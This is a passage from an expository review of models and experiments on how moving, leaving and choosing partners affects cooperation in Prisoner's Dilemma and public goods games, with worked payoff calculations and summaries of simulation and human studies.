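| 3 cooperators, 1 defector | 3 | 4.0 |
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 cooperator, 3 defectors | 1 | 1.6 |
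| 4 defectors | 0 | 0.4 |

A straight front of cooperators advances as it does on the full grid, since the cooperator at the edge earns 3 and the defector facing it only 1.6. The cluster also expands at a notch, where a defector touching two cooperators and two defectors earns 2.8, still less than 3. But a defector far enough into the cluster to touch three cooperators earns 4.0, more than the cooperators at the edge, so defection can spread from there.

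Helbing and Yu write the general condition for an agent to copy its best cooperating neighbour as

n₁R + n₂S > n₃T + n₄P.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cooperators and defectors around the most successful cooperating neighbour, and n₃ and n₄ are the corresponding numbers for the most successful defecting neighbour. If the inequality is reversed, the agent copies the defector. Each combination of neighbours defines a straight line in the space of payoffs. The share of cooperators changes abruptly when the payoffs cross one of these lines, as it does on the full grid when T crosses a threshold.

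The condition implies that the first cluster needs at least three cooperators in a row to spread, the same minimum as on the full grid at T = 1.4. The three must spread quickly, because noise has about a 14 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them in any step. Movement helps because a stray cooperator within range can join the group, which can then grow without waiting for a defector to convert.

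The payoffs in the escape runs lie exactly on one of the lines. A defector with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 4.0, the same as a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. If T were slightly higher, that defector would outscore every cooperator in the cluster. However, the benefit of movement does not depend on this tie. Helbing and Yu also varied P and S while keeping T at 1.3, starting from an even mix of the two types. Movement increased the share of cooperators, often more than doubling it, mainly where S was within 0.4 of P and P was below 0.7. That range includes strict games with P well above zero, which the experiments on random movement did not test. But these runs show only that cooperation can survive, and the published escape runs use a single, mild set of payoffs.

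### Free and accurate foresight

An agent in this model checks dozens of nearby empty sites, never misjudges the payoff at any of them and loses no payoff by checking. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, objected that this ability to foresee payoffs is a strong requirement and a key reason why cooperation does so well.

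The test is informative because each agent in the model always cooperates or always defects until it copies someone else. In *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents* (2009), Yu and Helbing point out that past behaviour is normally a poor guide to someone's future strategy. If agents could cooperate during the test and defect afterwards, the newcomer would learn nothing useful. Even in the model, the forecast can be too optimistic, because the new neighbours may move or change strategy before the newcomer plays them again.

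A small moving cost can stop some defectors' moves without stopping any cooperators' moves. In one version of Yu and Helbing's model, an agent moves only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the move. At the payoffs above, a cooperator's gain is always a whole number, so a flat cost below 1 would not stop any move it would otherwise make. A flat cost between 0.1 and 1 would stop a defector from moving to gain one more defecting neighbour, which is worth only 0.1.

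*The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare* (2024) examines higher costs of moving in a game about pollution. When the cost was low, agents gathered around cooperators, and on dense grids cooperators could become the majority even if 70 per cent of the population defected at the start. Above a threshold cost, agents stayed where they were. Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism*, likewise found that whether cooperation evolved among agents that moved strategically depended mainly on the cost of moving and the network of places they could move between. Cooperation evolved most reliably when every place was connected to every other.

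### Leaving without knowing what comes next

An agent needs much less information to leave a bad neighbour than to find a good one. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) distinguish opting out, which requires only experience of current partners, from opting in, which requires knowledge of strangers. They then test this distinction with people.

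The simplest rule for opting out is Athena Aktipis's walk-away rule, published in 2004. An agent stays with a partner that cooperates and moves away from one that defects. The agent doesn't need to remember particular individuals or make forecasts. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (2015) compares this to a rule for foraging, "stay if things are good, otherwise leave". Aktipis explains in *How to Walk Away* that two cooperators who use the rule stay together, while any pair that includes a defector breaks up. Defectors gain briefly from each new partner and then spend more time alone. The rule therefore raises assortment even though cooperators don't look for each other.

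In Aktipis's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, the walk-away rule could outperform tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. It could also invade a population of defectors with fewer initial cooperators than tit-for-tat needed. But an agent that leaves its partner gains nothing from cooperation until it finds another, which takes longer on a sparse grid. If cooperators sometimes defect by mistake, the rule also breaks up pairs of cooperators.

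Wu and colleagues combined a similar rule with imitation. Half the sites are empty, and in each round two neighbours play each other. If both cooperate, both stay. A cooperator that meets a defector moves to a random empty site nearby, and when two defectors meet, one of them moves. After a number of rounds, every agent compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour if it earned more.

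The outcome depended on how much agents played and moved before they copied one another. When only a small fraction of them had played, cooperators had no time to form clusters, and defectors usually took over. When each agent had played about once on average, cooperators took over for a wide range of costs and benefits. By then most defectors had driven one another apart, and an isolated defector that reached the edge of a cluster soon became a cooperator.

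Short moves helped cooperators more than moves to anywhere on the grid. When agents could go anywhere, more defectors landed in gaps inside the cooperators' clusters and broke them up. But in Helbing and Yu's model a longer range helped cooperators, because agents could compare sites before moving and a longer range gave them a better choice. When agents move blindly, a longer range only takes them further from their old neighbours.

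Fleeing from defectors can also destroy cooperation. In *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation* (2012), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had agents move to a random empty site anywhere on the grid, with probability proportional to the number of defecting neighbours. When every agent reacted this way, cooperators died out, even in the milder Snowdrift game. When agents instead stayed in place and replaced links to defectors with links to random others, cooperation could reach high levels, and a mix of the two reactions produced the most cooperation.

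The long moves explain only part of this, because Wu and colleagues found that cooperators could still win with moves of any length if agents played enough before copying. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an agent may copy a neighbour every time it plays, before it moves. A cooperator that has just met several defectors is therefore likely to have become a defector by the time it leaves.

### Dissatisfaction and reputation

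*Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals* (Roca and Helbing, 2011) gives its agents the least information. Each agent responds only to its own past and present payoffs. It does not imitate others and cannot observe their strategies or payoffs.

Agents play a public goods game. Each agent forms a group with its neighbours, of which there are at most eight, and every member contributes either one unit or nothing. The contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor, and all members share the result equally. Each agent also plays in the groups centred on its neighbours.

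Xia, Meloni and Moreno (2012), in *Effects of Environment Knowledge on Agglomeration and Cooperation*, give the model's equations. An agent compares its latest payoff with an aspiration, which lies between the lowest and highest payoffs it remembers:

aspiration = greediness × highest + (1 − greediness) × lowest.

For example, an agent with a greediness of 0.3 and remembered payoffs from 2 to 12 has a target payoff of 5. If it earns at least that much, it keeps its strategy and stays where it is. If it earns less, it may switch its strategy, move to a random empty site within range, or do both. It decides on each change separately, with a probability that rises with the shortfall and is 46 per cent for a shortfall of 4.

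Xia and colleagues reran this model with 5,000 agents, all initially defectors, on a grid of 10,000 sites. Every agent then earns zero and aims for zero, so only a small random disturbance makes some dissatisfied enough to try contributing. At a greediness of 0.3, and with contributions multiplied by five, about 70 per cent of agents ended up cooperating, and few were still moving. Roca said in *Cooperation vs. Competition* (Dambrot, 2011) that the model can explain cooperation "with absolutely no knowledge of others' behavior".

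This is also an escape from universal defection, and it requires neither foresight nor imitation. But it is weaker evidence than Helbing and Yu's result, for two reasons. First, agents that switched strategy at random would cooperate half the time, so 70 per cent should be compared with 50 per cent, not zero. Second, the dilemma disappears in small groups. When contributions grow fivefold, a member of a group of four gets back 1.25 units for each unit it contributes, so it gains by contributing whatever the others do. Contributors get back less than they put in only in groups of six or more. With half the sites empty, the average group at the start has five members, so many of the first contributors may have lost nothing.

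Roca and Helbing found that moderate greediness favours cooperation, and that evolution can select for it. If greediness keeps rising, agents earn more at first, but cooperation eventually collapses. Xia and colleagues studied agents that do observe their neighbours, and found that the extra information can help or harm cooperation depending on how agents use it. Cooperation increased when agents that moved copied the most successful neighbour at their new site. It fell sharply when agents were satisfied only if they earned more than their neighbours' average.

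Agents can also use records of what their neighbours did. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (2012), Cong, Wu and colleagues gave each agent a reputation score that rises when it cooperates and gradually fades. An agent is more likely to leave if its score is high compared with its neighbours'. It moves to a random empty site among the eight around it, usually one that has neighbours, and then copies the best earner. Scores in the model are always accurate, so it cannot be used to study what happens when agents forge their reputations.

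In the weak game, this rule helped cooperators when density was high and the temptation to defect, T, was low. In single runs from the same starting arrangement, 27 per cent of agents cooperated at the end without movement, and 52 or 71 per cent did with it, depending on how the reputation rule was set. When density was low or T was high, cooperators died out with movement, although some survived without it. Random steps broke up the few clusters that had formed, and agents could not tell where the other cooperators were. Letting agents move further did not help, for the same reason as in Wu and colleagues' simulations.

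Cooperation spread most when the cooperators on the edge of a cluster seldom moved. They held the edge until other cooperators joined them, whereas those that left often landed among defectors and disappeared. A strong tendency to flee defectors can therefore harm cooperation, because it affects the cooperators on the edge most.

### Roving defectors

Defectors can use mobility too. Dugatkin and Wilson (1991) and Enquist and Leimar (1993) studied cooperation among mobile animals and found that movement could undermine it. Gibbons and colleagues (2016) describe free riders that always defect and move quickly between groups of cooperators, leaving before they suffer any consequences. Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, raise the same concern about microbes that can move away after exploiting others.

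A simple calculation shows when roving pays. Suppose a defector exploits a cooperator for k rounds before the cooperator stops cooperating or leaves, and then spends s rounds without income looking for another. It averages kT/(k + s) per round, while a cooperator with a steady cooperative partner earns R. The defector does better if

s < k(T/R − 1).

With the conventional payoffs T = 5 and R = 3, a defector whose partners leave after one round must find its next victim in less than two thirds of a round to earn more than a cooperator in a stable partnership. If its partners tolerate six rounds of exploitation, it can search for almost four rounds and still earn more. Prompt departure, as under the walk-away rule, therefore protects cooperators, and anything that makes new victims easier to find helps defectors. The calculation overstates what cooperators earn, since it leaves out their losses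 while they are exploited and while they search for new partners.

Helbing and Yu argue that movement mainly helps defectors when agents choose their destinations at random. Random movement does lower assortment, as *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* (2015) also notes, while movement in response to poor conditions can raise it. But randomness cannot fully explain why movement helps defectors, because a mobile defector would do even better if it could see where the cooperators were. Defectors in Helbing and Yu's model can see this, and cooperation still spreads.

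### Cooperators and defectors in motion

In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let movement evolve. Each agent inherits its strategy, how often it moves and which directions it favours, with occasional mutations. It does not respond to its neighbours. Any number of agents can share a site, where they play a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and all face the same risk of death, so the population can grow or shrink.

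Members of a group of cooperators inherit similar directions, so the group stays together as it grows and moves across the grid. Then a mutation produces a defector inside the group. The defector's offspring inherit the same direction, so they keep up with the cooperators, exploit them and multiply until the group collapses. In one run, a group of cooperators formed at generation 931, defectors had appeared at its centre by generation 976, and almost all its cooperators were gone by generation 997. By then another group had formed elsewhere. Ichinose and colleagues call this chasing, although no agent pursues another.

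Cooperation therefore persists across the grid even though individual groups of cooperators keep collapsing. The cycle depends on mutation, which creates both the defectors that destroy each group and the cooperators that start the next. Without mutations between strategies, the chases never appeared. In 89 of 100 such runs the number of cooperators grew without limit, and in the other 11 the whole population died out. With mutation, populations whose direction of movement could evolve died out less often than those that moved only at random or all in one direction.

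### Why the results differ

In Helbing and Yu's model, each site holds only one agent, so a defector can enter a cluster only through an empty site. When a site opens up, nearby cooperators can compete for it, and Helbing and Yu found that a cooperator is more likely to fill it as long as most agents within range cooperate. Where agents can share sites, as in the model of Ichinose and colleagues, cooperators cannot keep a defector out by occupying every site in a cluster.

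Imitation also helps clusters of cooperators grow. Helbing and Yu's defectors become cooperators when they see a cooperator earning more, so a defector stuck at the edge of a cluster often joins it. A free rider that always defects and then moves on never becomes a cooperator, however little it earns. Helbing and Yu report that their conclusions held when they added a small fraction of agents that always defected, which leaves open what would happen if such agents were common.

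Whether cooperators or defectors win also depends on how fast agents move compared with how fast they imitate or reproduce. Cooperators need time to leave defectors and find one another before they copy a defector's strategy. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, changing only the number of games between rounds of copying could turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators. Fast movement helps cooperators less if defectors can also find new victims quickly, because defectors then lose little when a partner leaves.

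Cooperators may also benefit from a tendency to stay together. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) describes moving agents whose tendencies to cooperate and to stay close to others can both evolve. Their groups repeatedly merge and split, and cooperators and defectors coexist. Far more agents cooperate when both traits evolve than when only cooperation does, even though the agents don't need to identify defectors or compare destinations.

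## Leaving and choosing partners without a grid

An agent that moves away from a defector on a grid also leaves its other neighbours, and it can only move to an empty site. But a firm can drop one supplier and keep the rest. In models of such partnerships, agents play in pairs, or along the links of a network, until someone ends the partnership. The freedom to leave can sustain a high level of cooperation by itself in these models. It also lets defectors avoid retaliation, so it can't make everyone cooperate with strangers.

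### Four ways to change partners

An agent can change partners by relocating, leaving, refusing or selecting, and each requires different information.

| Action | What the agent must know | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Nothing if it moves at random, otherwise something about the sites it could reach | All its neighbours at once |
| Exit | How its current partner behaved | One partnership ends, and chance decides the next partner |
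| Refusal | Something about a candidate before they play | That candidate does not become a partner |
| Active selection | Enough about several candidates to rank them | The agent gets a particular partner, if that partner agrees |

An agent that can only leave a partner has to play a defector once to discover that it defects. Leaving therefore limits the loss to one round, while refusing to play can prevent it. The abandoned defector also goes back to looking for partners, so another agent will meet it.

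Authors use these terms inconsistently. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can leave but know nothing about their next partner, which this report calls exit. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* lists other names for such games, including voluntarily separable games and conditional dissociation games.

In most of these models, an agent that leaves soon finds another partner, but in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let agents leave and live alone. This made cooperation more likely if the payoff for living alone was neither too high nor too low. If it is lower than the payoff for mutual defection, an agent does better to stay with a defector and defect as well, and if it is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation, nobody needs a partner.

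### Hit and run

Suppose a defector exploits a partner for one round, the pair breaks up, and the defector finds a new partner immediately. Let f be the share of cooperators among free partners, meaning those currently looking for someone to play with. With the conventional payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the defector averages

5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f

per round. A cooperator in a lasting pair earns 3, so the roving defector does better when f is above one half. It loses no time searching, so its income depends only on whom it meets.

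If everyone cooperates with strangers, f is 1 and a single defector that changes partners every round earns 5 each time. A population of such cooperators therefore cannot be stable when agents are free to leave. Strategies such as tit-for-tat can support full cooperation when agents cannot leave, but Graser and colleagues point out that a cheat who is free to leave can do so before its partner retaliates.

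Refusal would considerably lower a defector's average payoff. At f = 0.7, a defector that nobody recognises averages 3.8 per round. If cooperators recognise and refuse it half the time, and it earns nothing in those rounds, its average falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.05, well below what lasting cooperators earn.

### Why free partners are worse than average

Even when agents cannot refuse a partner, hit-and-run defectors get a lower payoff than they would if their partners were drawn at random from the whole population. Cooperators who find each other stop looking for partners, so they make up a smaller share of the agents still looking than of the population.

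In an example population of 100 agents, 80 cooperate and 20 defect. They pair up at random, and only pairs in which both cooperated stay together. In the first round everyone is free, so f is 0.8 and defectors average 4.2. About 64 of the cooperators meet each other and stay together. The other 16 meet defectors and leave, so the next round's free partners are 16 cooperators and 20 defectors. Now f is 0.44 and defectors average about 2.8. One round later f is about 0.31, although 80 per cent of the population still cooperates.

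This results from the Out-for-Tat rule, which keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. Aktipis's walk-away rule applies the same idea to agents that move. In *The option to leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2010) found that leaving in response to a partner's behaviour, which they call conditional dissociation, can support a lasting mix of cooperators and defectors. Their agents could also change how they treated a partner they stayed with, so leaving was not the only influence on cooperation.

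*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) removes this complication by using a simpler model. Each agent has fixed rules for three choices: whether to cooperate, whether to stay with a partner that cooperated, and whether to stay with one that defected. This gives eight possible strategies. In every round, agents without a partner pair up at random, everyone plays, and either partner can end the pair. Some agents then die and are replaced by newcomers, who copy existing strategies in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional random mutations.

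With this model we can work out how many defectors a population of Out-for-Tat cooperators can support. Let L be the average number of rounds that a pair of cooperators lasts before one of them dies. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability f and earns 3 for L rounds on average. Otherwise it meets a defector, earns S = 0 for one round and leaves. Its average payoff per round is therefore

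3fL / (fL + 1 − f),

compared with 1 + 4f for a defector.

If agents live 20 rounds on average, L is about 10. The two payoffs are then equal at two values of f, about 0.07 and 0.41. Below 0.07, cooperators rarely find each other, so defectors earn more. Between the two values, cooperators earn more and become more common. Above 0.41, defectors find so many victims that they earn more again. If f starts above 0.07, the population therefore tends towards f = 0.41.

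At that point about 77 per cent of the whole population cooperates, and both types average about 2.6. A cooperator's partner cooperates in 88 per cent of rounds and a defector's in 41 per cent, so assortment is 0.47. Pairs form at random, so the assortment comes from differences in how long they last.

As lifetimes grow, the upper value of f approaches one half, where hit and run earns as much as a lasting cooperative pair. Nearly all agents then cooperate, although about half the free partners are defectors. With lifetimes below about 11 rounds, cooperators never earn as much as defectors, because their pairs end too soon to make up for the rounds in which defectors exploited them.

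### Escaping from defection by leaving

Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 agents with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a 5 per cent chance of mutation, meaning that a newcomer's strategy was random. They ran the simulation separately for each of the eight strategies, with every agent using that strategy at the start. When agents lived 50 rounds on average, every run reached a high level of cooperation, including the four that started with only defectors. When they lived five rounds, cooperation almost disappeared in every run. Mutation was equally common in both sets of runs, so it cannot directly explain the high level of cooperation.

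In a run that started with cooperators who never leave, defectors stayed with them and exploited them until most of these cooperators had died out. Cooperators who leave defectors then took over, because nobody could exploit them for more than one round and they formed lasting pairs with each other.

Whether a population escapes universal defection depends heavily on the mutation rate, because cooperators earn less than defectors until there are enough of them to meet each other. In the equations that approximate the simulations, every starting population reached cooperation at a mutation rate of 5 per cent if lifetimes exceeded 38 rounds. Lifetimes had to exceed 182 rounds at a mutation rate of 1 per cent, and 1,000 rounds at 0.1 per cent. At all three rates, cooperation could survive with lifetimes as short as eight or nine rounds, but only if enough agents cooperated to begin with.

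Izquierdo and colleagues found that delays in finding partners did not change their conclusions. A cooperator that leaves a defector earns little while it waits for a new partner, but defectors separate more often than cooperators and so spend more time waiting.

### Earning trust before cooperating

In this model some defectors always remain, because cooperators trust every new partner at once. In their 2009 work on voluntarily separable games, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara studied another solution. New partners defect for a fixed number of rounds and begin cooperating only if both have stayed. After that, each stays only while both cooperate, so anyone who cheats has to start again with a stranger.

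Suppose partners defect for one round before they cooperate. With the conventional payoffs, a roving defector earns 1 in the first round and 5 in the second by exploiting its partner, then starts again with someone else. It averages 3, the same as an agent in a cooperative pair that never ends. If pairs sometimes break up by chance, honest agents also have to start again and average less than 3, so one round is not enough to deter cheating. With two rounds of mutual defection, the roving defector earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of about 2.3. This deters cheating if pairs have at least a 62 per cent chance of surviving each round.

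We can write the general condition in terms of the benefit b and the cost c. Suppose partners defect for n rounds first, and let δ be the probability that chance does not separate a pair after a round. An agent that cheats once cooperation has begun saves c immediately. It then has to go through n rounds of mutual defection with a new partner, and loses b − c in each round in which it would otherwise still have been cooperating. Cheating does not pay if

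(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ c.

This rearranges the condition that Graser and colleagues derive from the 2009 result. At δ = 0.8, one round of mutual defection is enough if the benefit is at least 2.25 times the cost, and two rounds are enough if it is at least about 1.7 times. Below 1.25 times, no number of rounds is enough.

Honest agents also lose from this rule, because they must go through the opening rounds with every new partner, even after a break-up that was nobody's fault. At δ = 0.8, they lose 20 per cent of the gains from constant cooperation with one opening round and 36 per cent with two. The shortest opening period that deters cheating is therefore the best. Agents need no records of the past to use this rule, so a defector cannot avoid the opening rounds by changing its name.

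Trust-building can also destabilize the mix of Out-for-Tat cooperators and defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues consider an agent that defects first, stays if its partner also defected, and then cooperates. Against the existing agents, it does as well as a defector, because every partnership ends after one round. When two of these agents meet, they stay together and cooperate after the first round. This agent can therefore replace the defectors, although it could not arise in the original model, where each agent always takes the same action.

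### Leaving or retaliating

An agent can respond to a defector by leaving or by staying and defecting. Graser and colleagues compared these responses using agents that defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second. If the partner later defects, one type leaves and the other stays and defects for as long as the pair lasts.

When defectors are rare, they earn more if their partners leave than if their partners stay and retaliate. Suppose a single agent that always defects enters a large population, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8. It averages 0.48 per round if the other agents stay and retaliate, and 1.33 if they leave, because it soon finds a new victim. The agents already there average 1.6 in both cases, so the defector still earns less than they do, but it exploits more of them when they leave.

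As defectors become more common, leaving becomes more effective than retaliating. Leaving keeps returning defectors to the pool of free partners, where they increasingly meet each other. Retaliation does not have this effect, because it keeps each defector with its current partner. When agents who leave, agents who retaliate and constant defectors compete directly, those who leave do better than those who retaliate unless defectors make up more than about 91 per cent of free partners, by which point the constant defectors are already winning.

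Graser and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents could evolve a very wide range of strategies. Agents could respond to what a partner had done in earlier rounds, and in one version they could also leave. For every combination of benefit and δ, cooperation was at least as common when agents could leave as when they couldn't. Averaged over benefits from one to six times the cost, cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave, though Graser and colleagues note that the exact figure depends on that range. Even at the most favourable settings, agents cooperated about 79 per cent of the time.

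No level of cooperation in this model is permanent. When everyone cooperates, agents that never punish defectors earn as much as agents that do, so the ones that never punish can spread by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. In the simulations, populations repeatedly lost cooperation and regained it.

The option to leave also creates a new route out of universal defection. When everyone defects, an agent that always leaves after one round earns the same as the rest, and its strategy can take over by luck. A mutant may then appear that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner that also stayed. It earns no less than the others when they leave it, and more when it meets another of its kind. This route works at any δ above zero, whereas the corresponding route without exit requires a high enough δ. But a single mutant with no advantage takes over a population of 100 only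 about once in 100 attempts, so escape can take a long time.

### Changing links in a network

In a network, agents have several partners and can replace one while keeping the others. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts showed in 2006 that cooperation can prevail when agents adjust their social ties as well as their strategies. Later models vary how fast agents replace partners and what they know about potential new partners.

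Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016), in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, place 400 agents at fixed positions. An agent keeps its links to the nearest others but can replace more distant ones. Each time the model picks an agent, it does one of two things:

- with probability w, it drops the replaceable partner with the worst reputation and forms a new link;
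- otherwise, it compares its total payoff with a random partner's and may copy that partner.

Reputation is the number of times an agent has cooperated, and it is always accurate. With probability p, an agent links to the candidate with the best reputation within its search range. Otherwise it links to a random one. At p = 0, agents choose which partners to drop but not who replaces them, which is close to exit. At p = 1, they always link to the candidate with the best reputation in range.

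Cooperation spread when agents replaced partners quickly and cooperating cost little relative to its benefit. When they replaced partners slowly and the cost was high, defectors who could search the whole network did best. Cooperators could not drop these defectors fast enough, and the defectors' long search range helped them find new cooperators to exploit. As on a grid, the outcome depends on how fast agents change partners relative to how fast they copy one another.

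How far agents could search for partners also mattered. In a run where all agents could search everywhere, some cooperators gained links across the whole network. An agent's payoff is the sum over all its partners, so a well-connected cooperator can earn a lot, and others copy it. When agents could only search nearby, no agent could have more than 24 partners. In that case, changing partners helped cooperation at first, but defectors eventually prevailed.

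Cooperation generally increased with p because cooperators found each other more reliably. But more information did not always favour searching far away, which carried an extra payoff penalty. At one setting, cooperators who searched everywhere were most common at p = 0.15. At p = 0.5, they drove the defectors to extinction, but then cooperators who searched only nearby replaced them because searching nearby avoided the extra penalty.

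These agents do not refuse partners for having defected. In the main version, every candidate accepts a new link, which makes sense because no encounter gives a negative payoff. If a cooperator lost payoff by meeting a defector, it would have a reason to refuse. Khoo and colleagues also tested links that both sides had to accept, but acceptance depended on distance, not reputation. Their results therefore show what selection and dropping partners can do, but not how much refusing defectors would add.

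### When cooperation pays for a learner

In all the models above, strategies spread by copying or reproduction. An agent that learns only from its own rewards doesn't imitate successful neighbours, so it will cooperate more only if cooperating improves its own later payoffs. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) calculates when this happens.

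Each agent in the model cooperates with a fixed probability, its cooperation rate, until it learns. One agent at a time plays a short series of rounds and then learns by policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of actions that were followed by higher total rewards. A partner's next action does not depend on what the learner did to it, so no agent reciprocates. Out-for-Tat applies automatically to every pair.

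With only two rounds, we can add up what the learner gains by cooperating instead of defecting:

1. Cooperating in the first round costs c, whatever the partner does.
2. If the learner defected in the first round, its next partner is a random one, whose expected cooperation rate is the population average, m.
3. If the learner cooperated, a partner with rate y also cooperated with probability y, and then it stays. Otherwise the learner gets a random new partner. The expected rate of its second partner is therefore the average of y² + (1 − y)m over the population, which equals m plus the variance of the cooperation rates.
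4. Cooperating in the second round costs another c, and there is no later round in which to recover it.

A partner that cooperates gives the learner b, so the total gain from cooperating is

b × variance − 2c.

Variance in cooperation rates matters because a partner that has just cooperated probably cooperates often. If all agents cooperate at the same rate, a stranger is as likely to cooperate as the current partner, so the learner gains nothing by keeping its partner.

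If b = 20 and c = 1, and half the agents cooperate at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.9, a random partner cooperates half the time, but one that has just cooperated has an expected rate of 0.82. Cooperating in the first round raises the second partner's expected rate from 0.5 to 0.66. This increase equals the variance of the rates, 0.16, and adds 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 to the learner's expected payoff. Cooperating also lowers that payoff by 2, so the total gain is 1.2. If every agent cooperates at a rate of 0.5, the average rate is the same but the variance is zero, so cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 2 with no offsetting gain.

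The variance of rates between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Over two rounds, cooperation can therefore produce a gain only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues correctly state that b > 4c is necessary in this case, but that condition is too loose. With b = 6 and c = 1, even the greatest possible variance gives a gain of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

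### Longer episodes and the mirror rule

Longer series of rounds make cooperation easier to sustain. The learner pays c every time it cooperates, but in every round except the last, cooperating can also bring it a better partner. Russell and colleagues show that over H rounds the total gain is at least

(H − 1)(b × variance − c) − c.

Suppose half the agents have a rate of 0.2 and half have a rate of 0.8, so the variance is 0.09. With b = 20 and c = 1, the gain is −0.2 over two rounds and at least 0.6 over three. As H grows, the gain is certain to become positive if b × variance is more than c. The variance can be at most 0.25, so this condition requires b > 4c. A smaller b can be enough in practice, because a good partner may stay for several rounds and the formula counts only the first.

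Under the mirror rule, a pair stays together only if both defected. Over two rounds, this rule rewards cooperation as much as Out-for-Tat does. A learner that cooperates always gets a random new partner. A learner that defects keeps its partner if the partner also defected, and such partners tend to cooperate less than average. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, defecting lowers the second partner's expected cooperation rate from 0.5 to 0.34, and this difference of 0.16 is the same as under Out-for-Tat.

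Learners earn more overall under Out-for-Tat because it gives cooperators better partners than average, while the mirror rule gives defectors worse ones. In episodes longer than two rounds, the lasting benefit of cooperating under Out-for-Tat is largest for learners that cooperate often, since they are more likely to keep a good partner. Under the mirror rule, it is largest for learners that defect often, since they are more likely to get stuck with a bad one.

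If pairs always stay together or always separate, the learner in this model never benefits from cooperating, because its action has no effect on its next partner and it loses c every time it cooperates.

### How learning changes the variance

When the variance is high enough, learners begin to cooperate more. This makes them more alike, which reduces the benefit of keeping a partner that has cooperated. If each learner follows its expected gain exactly, the process over two rounds stops short of full cooperation, when the variance has fallen to 2c/b (0.1 for b = 20 and c = 1).

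Real learners respond to individual outcomes rather than averages, and this randomness can drive their cooperation rates apart. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners over five million two-round episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. The starting rates had a variance of 0.05, so the formula gives an initial gain from cooperation of 0.15 − 0.2, which is slightly negative. The population nevertheless split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected, under both Out-for-Tat and the mirror rule. Chance differences in what the agents learned must first have raised the variance above 0.067, where the gain becomes positive. In another test, where all agents started with a cooperation rate of 0.5, a faster learning rate allowed a cooperative group to form.

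New partners in this model come from the whole population, so on average they are as cooperative as any other agent. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, they come from a pool in which defectors are overrepresented, which makes hit and run unprofitable. The variance condition therefore describes the benefit of keeping a good partner but leaves out the declining quality of free partners. As a next step, Russell and colleagues suggest a model in which the whole population chooses partners at the same time.

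Leaving cannot produce cooperation in a population where every learner always defects. The variance in cooperation rates is zero, so a learner that cooperated would lose c in each round, however long the episode. A learner whose cooperation rate is exactly zero never tries cooperating, and one whose rate is close to zero changes it very slowly. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, mutation keeps adding cooperators, but these learners need another source of variation before Out-for-Tat can help them.

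## What people do when they can move or choose partners

The agents in these models copy, leave or learn by rules that a researcher wrote, whereas people playing for money decide for themselves what to do. Experiments with people have produced very different results depending on how the players change partners. When they could walk around a grid, cooperation fell about as low as it does when nobody can move, but it often stayed high when they could cut and form links one at a time.

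### Twenty people on a grid

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, put groups of 20 students on a virtual grid of 8 by 8 cells, so that about 31 per cent of the cells had someone in them. Opposite edges join, and each cell has eight neighbouring cells. The payoffs are T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Each round has four steps:

1. Players see where their current neighbours are and what they last did, but not what they earned.
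2. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to every neighbour.
3. Each player chooses whether to step into a neighbouring empty cell. If several want the same cell, the computer picks one of them at random.
4. Everyone plays with whoever is now next to them.

Players can't see past their immediate neighbours, so they don't know whom they will meet after a step. They also have no names or numbers, so nobody can recognise a former neighbour.

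These payoffs are equivalent to a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 2 points for each neighbour and that neighbour gains 6. Each player also receives 2 points per neighbour, whatever anyone does. With R rescaled to 1, T is 1.33 and P is 0.33. In Helbing and Yu's simulations, directed movement often more than doubled the share of cooperators at payoffs close to these.

Movement had no such effect here. About 40 per cent of players cooperated at the start, then the share fell to around 20 per cent and stayed there. Clusters of cooperators formed when a few people near each other happened to cooperate in the same round, but they disappeared within a few rounds. Cooperators at the edge grew tired of being exploited and either defected or moved away.

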